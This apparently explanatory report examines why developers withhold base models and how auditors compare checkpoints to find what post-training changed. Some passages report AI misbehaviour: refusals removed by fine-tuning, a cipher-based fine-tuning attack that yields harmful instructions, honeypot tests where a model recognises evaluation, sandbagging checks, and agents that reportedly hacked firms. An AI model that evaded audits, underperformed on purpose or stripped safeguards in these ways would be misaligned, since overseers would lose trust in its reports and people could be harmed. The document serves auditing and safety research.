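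Instruction data in a published base model can lead auditors to underestimate the effect of deliberate training. For example, a model might refuse 5% of harmful requests after general pretraining, 40% after mid-training on assistant answers, and 90% after post-training. If the developer publishes the second checkpoint as the base, an auditor will measure a rise of 50 percentage points and may assume that the checkpoint's 40% refusal rate came from ordinary web text. Mid-training and post-training together actually raised the rate by 85 points.

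The comparison will also miss most hidden behaviour that the model learned in mid-training. But any difference the auditor does find must have appeared after the "Base" checkpoint, so contamination does little to undermine a positive finding. It mainly makes a clean result less reassuring. For people who redo the post-training, a contaminated base acts like the drifted reference in the KL penalty example.

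The European index also uses "base" in more than one sense. For Gemma and Olmo it means pretrained checkpoints, but for Nvidia's Llama Nemotron it means Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat model Nvidia built Nemotron directly from. Counting the models with a named base would therefore overestimate how many have a published pretrained base.

### What developers have said

LG released only instruction-tuned versions of its EXAONE 3.5 models in December 2024. In deltanym's *Base model*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user asked for the base weights on behalf of researchers and people who fine-tune models. LG replied that it had decided to release only the instruct models "as a result of internal discussions", which it did not describe, and that it would try to take the feedback into account in its next release. In August 2026 the European index still listed EXAONE's base as unspecified.

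Users have been asking for the Qwen3-32B base since the model came out. Hugging Face lists six requests, the last about six months after the first. The company gives no explanation in the Qwen thread with the most comments.

Alibaba has cited unpublished base models as evidence of its progress. Its model card for Qwen3-Next states that the 80B base outperforms Qwen3-32B-Base at 10% of the training cost. In ricardo-rei's *No base model*, a user who had read this looked for the 80B base and couldn't find it. The 32B base wasn't available either, so nobody outside Alibaba could repeat the comparison. Another user argued to Qwen that publishing the missing Qwen3 bases would let people reproduce benchmark results, check predictions about how performance grows with size, and fine-tune for subjects such as novels.

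The developers haven't explained their decisions, so we can only infer their reasons. Competition is a plausible one. A base model is a good starting point for a rival's post-training, and comparing it with the post-trained model would let the rival study what the developer had changed. Developers who give away weights still worry about other companies profiting from them. For example, the licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

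Developers may also withhold base models because demand is low. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that releasing one good open model can quickly win a company users and influence. A base model adds little to that if few people download it. Moonshot's collection page showed about 4,700 monthly downloads for Kimi-K2-Base and 96,300 for the first Kimi-K2-Instruct. But Qwen3.5-9B-Base had about 430,000, probably because far more people have the hardware to run it. Low demand might therefore explain why a developer withholds a base model with trillions of parameters, but it is a poor explanation for withholding a 27B one.

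### The case for withholding a base

The safety argument against publishing base models is that they haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a malicious user has no safeguard to remove. Even a weak safeguard might stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around it. Developers also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The security risks of releasing weights are also growing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Open models are acquiring similar skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 study in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 wrote one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, working from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached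 users.

Publishing the base could also let attackers bypass better safeguards. For example, if a developer has used LoX to strengthen a chat model's refusals, an attacker who has the base can ignore the chat model and post-train the base without any safety data. As such techniques improve, developers lose more protection by publishing the base.

Finally, releasing a base model gives competitors the results of very expensive pretraining. A competitor could use it to build a strong assistant while spending much less on safety than the original developer did. This worry applies to any open release, but a competitor that starts from a chat model has to work around the original developer's post-training.

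### Removing refusals from a released model

The argument about refusals is much weaker if the developer has already published the chat model. The Safe LoRA experiments showed that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusals. An unskilled user doesn't need to do this, because altered copies of major models appear online within days. Such a copy is probably also more useful to an attacker than the base model, since it still follows instructions and can hold a conversation. The Firefox result is a reason for caution about releasing any capable model, but it is weak evidence about base models in particular, because Epoch AI used a model that anyone could already download.

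Thinking Machines accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model, so it tested Inkling and Inkling-Small without them. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its evaluations of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned models offered no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

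This was one of three parts of the assessment. In another, the company tested the models' dangerous knowledge, their behaviour when using tools, and their responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. It paired the harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, which helps to reveal needless refusals. In the third part, four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release:

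- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tested weapons-related and cyber capabilities.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

None of them found a capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

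A developer can also use this approach to decide whether to publish a base model. If the chat model is safe enough to publish even without refusals, publishing its base probably adds little risk. The Inkling study doesn't prove this, because Thinking Machines trained its models to comply, which is different from teaching them new dangerous skills. A well-funded attacker might get more out of a base by training it extensively. The published assessment also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were.

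A more general problem is that the assessment measures risk relative to models that are already available. If every developer does this, each release can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps growing. Thinking Machines acknowledges part of this problem, saying that matching existing models is not sufficient by itself and that its judgement will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

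The argument about stronger safeguards is more convincing. If developers learn to make refusals that survive fine-tuning, publishing the base model would give attackers a way around them. No method in the earlier sections comes close to making refusals that durable. LoX only halved harmful compliance after one attack, which would still leave an attacker with a usable model.

Filtering the pretraining data might avoid the conflict. Thinking Machines points to early evidence that removing documents about dangerous weapons lowers a model's scores on harmful tasks without affecting unrelated abilities. The base model would lack this knowledge too, so the developer could publish it without undoing the safeguard. It isn't yet clear whether a capable model could work out the missing knowledge. Filtering seems best suited to biology, where much of what an attacker needs comes from specific experimental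 findings, and less suited to cyberattacks, which depend more on general programming skill.

A developer that is unsure whether to publish its base model can widen access in stages. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a monitored interface, then allowing fine-tuning on the company's servers, and then releasing open weights if the evidence supports it. It also recommends giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals. The company proposes this for its models in general, but it would suit a base model just as well.

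### The case for publishing

Publishing a base model lets people outside the company check what post-training changed. The crosscoder study of Gemma 2 and the WeightWatch comparison of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were possible because those developers had released their base models. Nobody outside the companies can repeat that work on Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, whose base models are withheld. If more developers withhold theirs, researchers will have to study older or smaller models and assume the results apply to newer, larger ones.

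Qwen has published sparse autoencoders, which are interpretability tools, for Qwen3.5-2B-Base and for the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B. Without the 27B base model, outsiders can't tell which of the post-trained 27B model's features came from post-training.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the best evidence on how researchers use open weights. It covers about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. Of these, 258 used the models in ways that generally required the weights. The table gives the share of those 258 papers for each use, and many papers had more than one. The last column is inferred from the nature of each use and was not part of the study.

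| Use | Share of papers | Would a post-trained model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Often |
| Examining internals | 27% | Yes, except to find out what post-training changed |
| Compression | 27% | Yes |
| Other modifications | 16% | Usually |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Possibly, but a base is the natural starting point |
| Combining models | 8% | Usually |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Yes |

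Researchers did far less with closed models. All 129 papers in the sample that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved sending prompts. Miller and colleagues found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's interface, but only through a separate search. Some open-weight research was directly about safety. One group edited individual layers and found that even small changes could produce unaligned answers about subjects such as biotechnology. Another strengthened several layers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

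The study makes a strong case for releasing weights, but a weaker one for releasing base models in particular. It didn't record whether each paper used a pretrained or a post-trained checkpoint, and six papers in the sample used the weights of Phi-3, which had no published base. The sample also favours highly cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract, and it stops at 2024, before most of the comparison methods in earlier sections existed. Continued pretraining, the use that most clearly calls for a base, was rare. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because it needs more data and computing power than many researchers have.

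The strongest argument for publishing a base model is therefore mainly that people who audit the developer's post-training need it, which is narrower than the general case for open models. There are few such auditors, so download figures are a poor measure of how much they lose when a base model is withheld.

When a developer doesn't release a base model, some people try to recreate one from the post-trained model. One team continued pretraining the post-trained Qwen3-32B on multilingual text to restore a "pre-training style" model before adding its own training. Others have tried to rebuild a base for gpt-oss. A model made this way may write like a base model and be a better starting point for new post-training, but it may still contain whatever the developer's post-training added.

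## Rebuilding the base model of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), both went through supervised fine-tuning and then a "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning. The released weights come from the end of this process. The newsletter Turing Post pointed out that OpenAI did not release the base models, which the announcement doesn't mention.

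OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discusses the danger that attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals. OpenAI tried this on the larger model, using biology and cybersecurity data, and concluded that the resulting model stayed below the "High" capability threshold in its safety framework. Like Thinking Machines' test of Inkling, this test could have informed a decision about the base model.

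### Retraining on web pages

Within two weeks Jack Morris, a Cornell Tech doctoral student and Meta researcher who had led the work on SELECT, published a substitute called gpt-oss-20b-base. He first tried to get ordinary text out of the released model with clever prompts, but this didn't work. VentureBeat (2025) reports that a conversation with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman then led him to a different idea, that a very small update might be enough to make the model behave like a base model again if the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights.

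In *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris, posting as jxm, describes the update as a rank-16 LoRA on three of the model's 24 layers (7, 15 and 23, counting from zero). It affects only their MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. It has about 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion.

The training data came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. VentureBeat reported about 20,000 documents, while the settings on the model card (1,500 steps of 16 samples) imply 24,000. The documents had no chat formatting, and the model learned to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Morris then merged the update into the model's weights.

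The run took four days on eight GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, whereas OpenAI used more than 200,000 to train the original 20b model. The run still changed the model's behaviour noticeably. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the rebuilt model continues with more quiz questions, as a web page might.

### How much post-training changes

Morris's reasoning resembles the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes three kinds of supporting evidence: developers can adapt a pretrained model with little data, by updating few parameters, or by controlling its output without training. The paper measures how long a program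 has to be to get a given level of performance from a model. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, post-training made these programs much shorter, which suggests that post-training made existing abilities easier to access.

Weight measurements also support the idea. *Shadow-FT* (2025) found that the base and instruct weights of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that groups of problematic words in the output layers of base models survived post-training. It also cites work by Mukherjee and colleagues in which reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

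A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in a model's activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base explained only about half of the variance in the chat version's activations, though some of that shortfall may be ordinary autoencoder error. Critics of the hypothesis have also shown that performance on many tasks keeps improving through substantial post-training. Lambert expects the elicitation view to fit less well as models undergo more reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss underwent a lot of it.

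Even if the hypothesis is right, it mainly helps people who want to study what the model learned in pretraining. An auditor wants to know what post-training added, and even a very small change could include a hidden objective.

### Recovering a distribution without recovering the weights

Morris claims to have recovered only "the base model's *distribution* with some error" (quoted in VentureBeat), not the original weights. Very different weights can produce the same distribution, just as the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both doubled the input in the task vector example.

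Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. In the base version the weights are (3, 1), so the network triples its input. Post-training changes them to (3, 3), so the network multiplies its input by nine. Someone who has only this released version retrains the first weight until the network triples its input again, which gives (1, 3).

| | Weights | Output for an input of 1 | Released weights minus these |
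|---|---|---|---|
| True base | (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 2) |
| Released model | (3, 3) | 9 | (0, 0) |
| Rebuilt base | (1, 3) | 3 | (2, 0) |

The rebuilt network behaves exactly like the base, but its weights are farther from the base's than the released model's are (2.8 instead of 2). Post-training changed only the second weight, but the subtraction makes it look as if only the first changed.

gpt-oss-20b-base has the same attention weights as the model OpenAI released, and all the same weights in 21 of its 24 layers. Any changes that OpenAI's post-training made to these weights therefore remain.

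Experiments on other models also show that restoring a model's earlier behaviour doesn't necessarily restore its earlier weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning partly restored refusals that had been removed by editing models' weights, but did not reverse the edits. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines whether removing one stage of training can produce the model that would have existed without it. The researchers put each base model through the same four stages in four different orders, then tried to make each resulting model unlearn the safety stage. They conclude that unlearning cannot produce that model in general, because the result depends on the order of training.

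### What remains of the assistant

The rebuilt model will write things the released model would refuse to write, such as instructions for building a weapon. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. The passages are good evidence that text memorized in pretraining is still in the weights, since the model is unlikely to have learned them from a small sample of web pages. The lack of refusals is weaker evidence that the model has returned to its base, because fine-tuning on almost any harmless data can make a model refuse less.

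The rebuilt model sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot when a prompt labels its turns "Human" and "Assistant". This behaviour may come from pretraining rather than post-training. OpenAI's pretraining data runs to June 2024, by which time the web contained many chatbot conversations, so the true base model might do the same.

Clearer evidence comes from using the rebuilt model with harmony, OpenAI's original chat template. In this format, the model can still do reasoning tasks, though less well than the released model. OpenAI trained the models to reason in harmony during post-training, so the retraining seems to have changed how the model handles plain text while leaving much of the assistant's behavior intact when the template is used. Describing the base model as rebuilt "with some error" may therefore be fair for web pages but not for conversations.

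### Measuring the error

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much gpt-oss-20b-base differs from the true base model, because that would require the true base. Morris planned to try the approach on instruct models such as Qwen's, some of which have public bases, but there doesn't appear to be a published measurement. CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page lists an average score of 48.9% on a leaderboard of Polish-language tasks. This score measures ability, and a model could match it without resembling the missing base.

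A researcher could apply the same recipe to a model with a public base and compare the rebuilt model with the true base. Suppose that on fresh web pages, the released model's average KL divergence from the true base is 0.40 per token and the rebuilt model's is 0.10, so the retraining has removed three-quarters of the divergence. On conversations, the figures might be 2.0 and 1.8, a reduction of only a tenth. An average over web pages alone would not show this difference.

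Training the true base on the same web pages would also show how much of the error comes from the choice of text. Olmo 3's reasoning models would be a good test case, because a researcher could use the intermediate checkpoints to see whether the rebuilt model is closer to the pretrained base or to a partly post-trained version.

### Using the rebuilt model as a reference

An auditor would need the rebuilt model, gpt-oss-20b-base, only to examine OpenAI's own post-training. That requires the model as it was before post-training, but the rebuilt model was derived from the released one. Its Hugging Face page lists openai/gpt-oss-20b as its "base model", which is correct in the sense of its immediate parent.

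For methods that subtract weights, this is fatal. If B is the true base, P is the change from OpenAI's post-training and L is Morris's LoRA update, then

release − rebuilt = (B + P) − (B + P + L) = −L.

P cancels whatever its value, so apart from rounding, the auditor gets back Morris's update with the sign reversed. WeightWatch would look for unusual directions in that update, and LoX would push the release further away from writing like a web page. SELECT, from Morris and colleagues, would look for text that undoes the FineWeb training.

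Activation methods have a similar problem. The two models have identical activations before the MLP in layer 7, so comparing earlier layers would find nothing. The activation difference lens uses activations from the middle layer, where any difference comes from the altered MLP in layer 7. A crosscoder could still find features that are stronger in the released model, but only those that Morris's update had weakened.

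Output comparisons are more useful, because the rebuilt model does write more like a base model. Diff Mining would probably list tokens related to reasoning and answering questions, correctly. But the list would also reflect the web text used for retraining. OpenAI's pretraining data focused on science, code and general knowledge, while FineWeb is a broad collection of web pages. If retraining on FineWeb made the model less likely to write code, an auditor might mistakenly attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training.

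The size of the difference is also an unreliable measure of OpenAI's post-training. KL divergence between the released model and the rebuilt one measures how far Morris's training moved the model. Training for twice as long would probably increase the divergence, even though OpenAI's post-training would be the same.

### Traits that survive the retraining

If post-training gave the released model a trait and the retraining did not remove it, the rebuilt base has the trait too, so comparing the two models does not reveal that post-training added it. The table illustrates this with invented rates for three behaviours. The last column shows what an auditor would find by comparing the release with the rebuilt base.

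| Behaviour | True base | Release | Rebuilt base | Real effect of post-training | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a lone question directly | 10% | 95% | 10% | +85 points | +85 points |
| Steers users towards one company's products | 2% | 30% | 30% | +28 points | 0 |
| Continues a technical page with code | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0 | +15 points |

The auditor correctly finds that post-training taught the model to answer questions, but misses a real bias towards one company's products. The apparent increase in code is false, because the retraining reduced the rate of code and post-training did not change it.

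More sensitive tools wouldn't help detect the product bias. If the two models' scores are equal, logit difference amplification has no difference to amplify. An auditor might find the bias by testing the released model directly, which doesn't require a reference model.

A trait like this could easily survive training on web pages, which corrects the model only where it predicts web pages badly. If the bias appears only when a user asks the assistant for advice, the training documents may never trigger it, so nothing in the training would specifically reduce it. Many auditors most want to find hidden behaviour that is confined to conversations, and this is probably among the most likely to survive. The bad behaviour in the conditional misalignment study survived later harmless training in much the same way.

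A rebuilt base model is a riskier reference than an original base model trained on some instruction data, because the retraining may have created a difference that an auditor finds.

An auditor could check for false findings by rebuilding the base twice, once with web pages and once with, say, scientific papers and code. A difference that appears with only one of the rebuilt bases probably comes from the choice of text. But neither comparison would show a trait that survived both rounds of retraining.

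## Closed models and who outside the company can compare checkpoints

OpenAI published the finished weights of gpt-oss, but the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 keep every checkpoint and only let customers send prompts to the released one. Outsiders therefore need the developer's permission to compare the released model with an earlier stage of the developer's own training.

### Comparisons that developers run themselves

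The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in September 2025, describes in detail how the company compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from the same training run and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic used logit difference amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs.

The main test used "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can keep its current role by falsifying sales records. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than either reference that a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent, and they often came earlier in the answer. In one scenario, the ordinary model treated the situation as real, while the amplified version wrote that the situation "appears designed to pressure me". Amplification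 also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic thinks this probably comes from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, which could make a model rude if taken too far.

Anthropic also compared activations. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one post-training snapshot, checked that the autoencoder worked on others, and measured which features grew stronger between an early snapshot and the final model. Features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most on the honeypots and similar tests, while feature activations barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

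On 100 honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognizing tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to as much as 8% or 9%, depending on the feature. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognizing the test, which no one could have learned from the score alone.

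Anthropic doesn't name a pretrained base model among the models it compared against. The early snapshot in the activation comparison came from post-training, so both checkpoints would contain anything the model had learned before then. Sonnet 4 is a different release, so a difference from it could come from any stage of training.

Anthropic repeated the activation comparison on later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers several post-training checkpoints and reports no particularly concerning pattern. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, as intended. Features for science-fiction AIs became less active on tests of misalignment. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active on many kinds of test, which is harder to connect to anything Anthropic was trying to teach.

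Anthropic also compared training snapshots of the same model, using a method that needs only their answers and a way to score them. A model that had learned to hide a dangerous skill might do worse late in training than it had earlier, so Anthropic looked for tasks where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score beat a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. It found eight among about 200. On three, the later snapshots had often refused to answer. Two others, both about weapons of mass destruction, remain unexplained, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledges that this check could miss subtle underperformance.

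### What outside evaluators get

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published lists of what developers gave it. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026) and later tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's account.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Interface to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Interface for 10 business days |
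| The model's reasoning | Visible | Visible |
| Other information | Questionnaire answers and a set-up guide | Scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and a staff interview |
| Pretrained base | Not listed | Not listed |

The second list may be incomplete, because METR also used a source of information about Mythos 5.1 that it can't disclose. METR could compare the answers of the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, but nothing on either list would let it read activations or subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's.

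Two other major evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the institute later tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Evaluators don't always get a version with fewer restrictions. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant wrote that Apollo could use Claude Fable only with the safeguards that block some AI research.

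Governments can also limit access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to Politico, which quoted a senior US official calling it standard policy for new frontier models. The models, which included Claude Opus 5.5, were already on sale, so the institute had missed the chance to test them before release.

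Base models may once have been easier to get. Another participant in the forum discussion recalled that OpenAI had shared the GPT-4 base model freely and that outsiders could get access by sending a Slack message, though most didn't bother because the post-trained model was so much more useful. The participant also said that developers were more reluctant to share helpful-only models. This is one person's memory of an informal practice, but it suggests that OpenAI did not always see letting outsiders prompt a base model as a serious danger. With that access, researchers could have compared GPT-4's answers before and after post-training.

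### Why a helpful-only model can't replace the base

Evaluators have good reason to ask for helpful-only models, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon reveals little if the model refuses. On the three Opus 4.6 tasks where later snapshots refused, the helpful-only snapshot answered and scored highly. A pretrained base model would also refuse less often, but it would be a poor choice for this test because it doesn't reliably follow instructions.

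For finding out what post-training changed, the helpful-only model has the opposite problem: it has already been through most of post-training. Suppose a developer starts with a base B, teaches it to follow instructions (I) and then trains it to refuse harmful requests (S). In terms of weights, an auditor who compares the release with the helpful-only model gets

(B + I + S) − (B + I) = S.

Comparing the model before and after refusal training isolates the effect of that training, which is useful for studying refusals. But if the model learned to flatter users during instruction training, both versions flatter them, and the comparison doesn't reveal that change. A comparison with the base model would reveal it, because the difference would include the effects of both instruction training and refusal training.

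Real helpful-only models may not fit this formula. A developer might train one on a separate branch or remove the safeguards from a finished model. The difference would then include side effects of that extra training, but a habit that both versions learned from the same examples would still be hard to see.

A version with fewer safeguards might not be a different checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has more safeguards. An evaluator with access to both could study the effect of those safeguards, but would have no weight differences to analyze. Anthropic also has a separate helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. It is unclear from METR's list whether OpenAI's "railfree" version has different weights or only fewer filters.

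### Whether European rules reach the base

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have adequate access to models, including, where appropriate, versions with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Companies that sign it must also weigh the security risks of that access and protect against them.

A company could probably satisfy this passage by providing a helpful-only model, although the phrase could literally cover a pretrained base model, which has had no safety training. The example describes a model that evaluators can use to measure dangerous capabilities, and the qualification "where appropriate" lets the company refuse to provide anything else. Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers the Code, provides for outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or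 both. Evaluators would need a clearer rule to get the base model.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It could use its power to demand documents to learn which checkpoints a company had compared and what the company found. It might also argue that it can't properly evaluate a model without the base model. The company could reply that the law covers the model it sells, not an internal checkpoint it has never offered to anyone.

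The Commission's first major dispute under these powers could help settle such questions. It concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales. But lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the Act does not cover internal testing, it probably does not cover an unreleased base model either.

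### Auditing a fine-tune by asking questions

Outsiders are better able to compare checkpoints when the training they are studying was done through a developer's fine-tuning service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer can then prompt both the original and the copy. This comparison doesn't require the base model, because the copy's training started from the original.

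Customers can also use these services to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could catch this misuse before anyone used the fine-tuned model. They made eight adversarial and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models. Each training example in the adversarial sets looked harmless by itself, so a content filter would not catch it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

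One of the attacks teaches the model a cipher. The training examples in plain English are all harmless, and the attacker later sends harmful requests in the cipher. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded question about making a bomb. Only the fine-tuned model understood it, and it replied in the same cipher with harmful instructions, which the agent decoded.

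Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools. The table shows how many audits of adversarial models raised an alarm at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of benign models.

| What the agent could do | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
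| Read the data and question both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the standard harmful requests | 35.6% |
| The same, but with those requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Comparing the two models' answers was almost useless without the training data, because the agent didn't know what to ask. The models usually behaved well unless a prompt contained the right cipher, trigger or system prompt. The training data contained clues to these, and using them to adapt the test requests raised the detection rate from 35.6% to 47.7%.

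The most effective set of tools also depends on how many false alarms a company will accept. With no false alarms allowed, the full set in the last row detected only 6.2% of attacks, while the set in the row above detected 45.3%. These figures are based on only five benign models, and some of the alarms about them may have been reasonable, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. A 1% false-alarm rate would also burden a large service with 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 legitimate fine-tunes.

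An outsider who could prompt a closed model and its base, but not see the training data, would be in roughly the same position as the agent in the first row. They could easily find broad effects of post-training, such as refusals, but would probably struggle to find a behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger. The logit-based methods described earlier can find some of what questioning misses, but most of them need more information than a text interface provides.

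### Verifying how a model was trained

A customer may also distrust the company. A provider could skip some of the training to save money, use a cheaper model or plant a backdoor, and a customer who never receives the weights would struggle to tell. In *AFTUNE*, a 2026 system from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the customer can check parts of the training without seeing the model:

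1. The provider publishes a hash of the model that training starts from. Jin and colleagues call this the base model, but it can be a finished chat model.
2. During training, the system divides the work into blocks, such as four layers over three training steps. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes, so the provider can't change the record later.
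3. After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check.
4. A secure enclave on the provider's machines recomputes those blocks. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove to a remote user which program it is running. It checks the stored numbers against the hashes, compares its own results with the record and sends the customer only the outcome.

Checking small blocks keeps the work within an enclave's limited memory. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. But Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

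*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) takes a similar approach without an enclave. The provider records every training step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the record before learning which steps the auditor will check. If there is a checkpoint every 20 steps and the auditor picks step 57, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 40 and repeats steps 41 to 57. This works only if repeating the training gives exactly the same numbers. Xia and colleagues achieved that for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

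The chance of catching a cheat depends on which steps the auditor checks. If a provider tampers with 5 of 200 steps and the auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad step is about 23%. ReplayAudit tries to raise this chance by first checking some steps with unusual changes in the training loss or the weights. Suppose the auditor checks five steps at random from the 20 most unusual and five from the other 180. If three of the bad steps are among those 20, the chance rises to about 62%. If none are, it falls to about 13%.

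In experiments across three training runs, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps where the provider had skipped the update. With enough checks to have a 90% chance of picking a bad step, ReplayAudit took 49% and 67% less time than random checking in two tests with altered learning rates. It took 38% longer in a test where the skipped updates all fell outside the unusual group. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to set the number of checks, which a real auditor couldn't do.

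ReplayAudit's auditor needs access to the model, its checkpoints and the training data, so only people the developer trusts with all three can audit a closed model. AFTUNE, by contrast, keeps the weights hidden from the customer. Neither system shows whether the training was harmless. If training on the agreed data gives the model a bad habit, the training will still pass the audit as long as it was done faithfully. It will also pass if the starting model already had a bad habit, because the hash shows only which file the provider used.

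The same idea could help with a developer's own post-training. An auditor who gets scores or activations from a private base has to trust that they come from the right checkpoint. A verified training record could show that the released model was trained from that base. However, both papers study fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training, so the record would also have to cover those answers and their rewards.

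### Security, secrecy and supervised access

Developers have two main reasons to deny outsiders access to a private base model. One is security, because a stolen base model would carry the same risks as a published one. The other is secrecy, because a comparison that shows what post-training changed may also reveal the developer's post-training methods.

Security is a strong reason to withhold the weights but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't copy the base model directly, and the developer can limit and monitor the prompts. For methods that need activations, the evaluator could work on the company's machines and leave with only the results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which could allow this. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that many employees already have sensitive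 access. If far fewer outsiders had access, perhaps a fifth as many, the added risk could be small.

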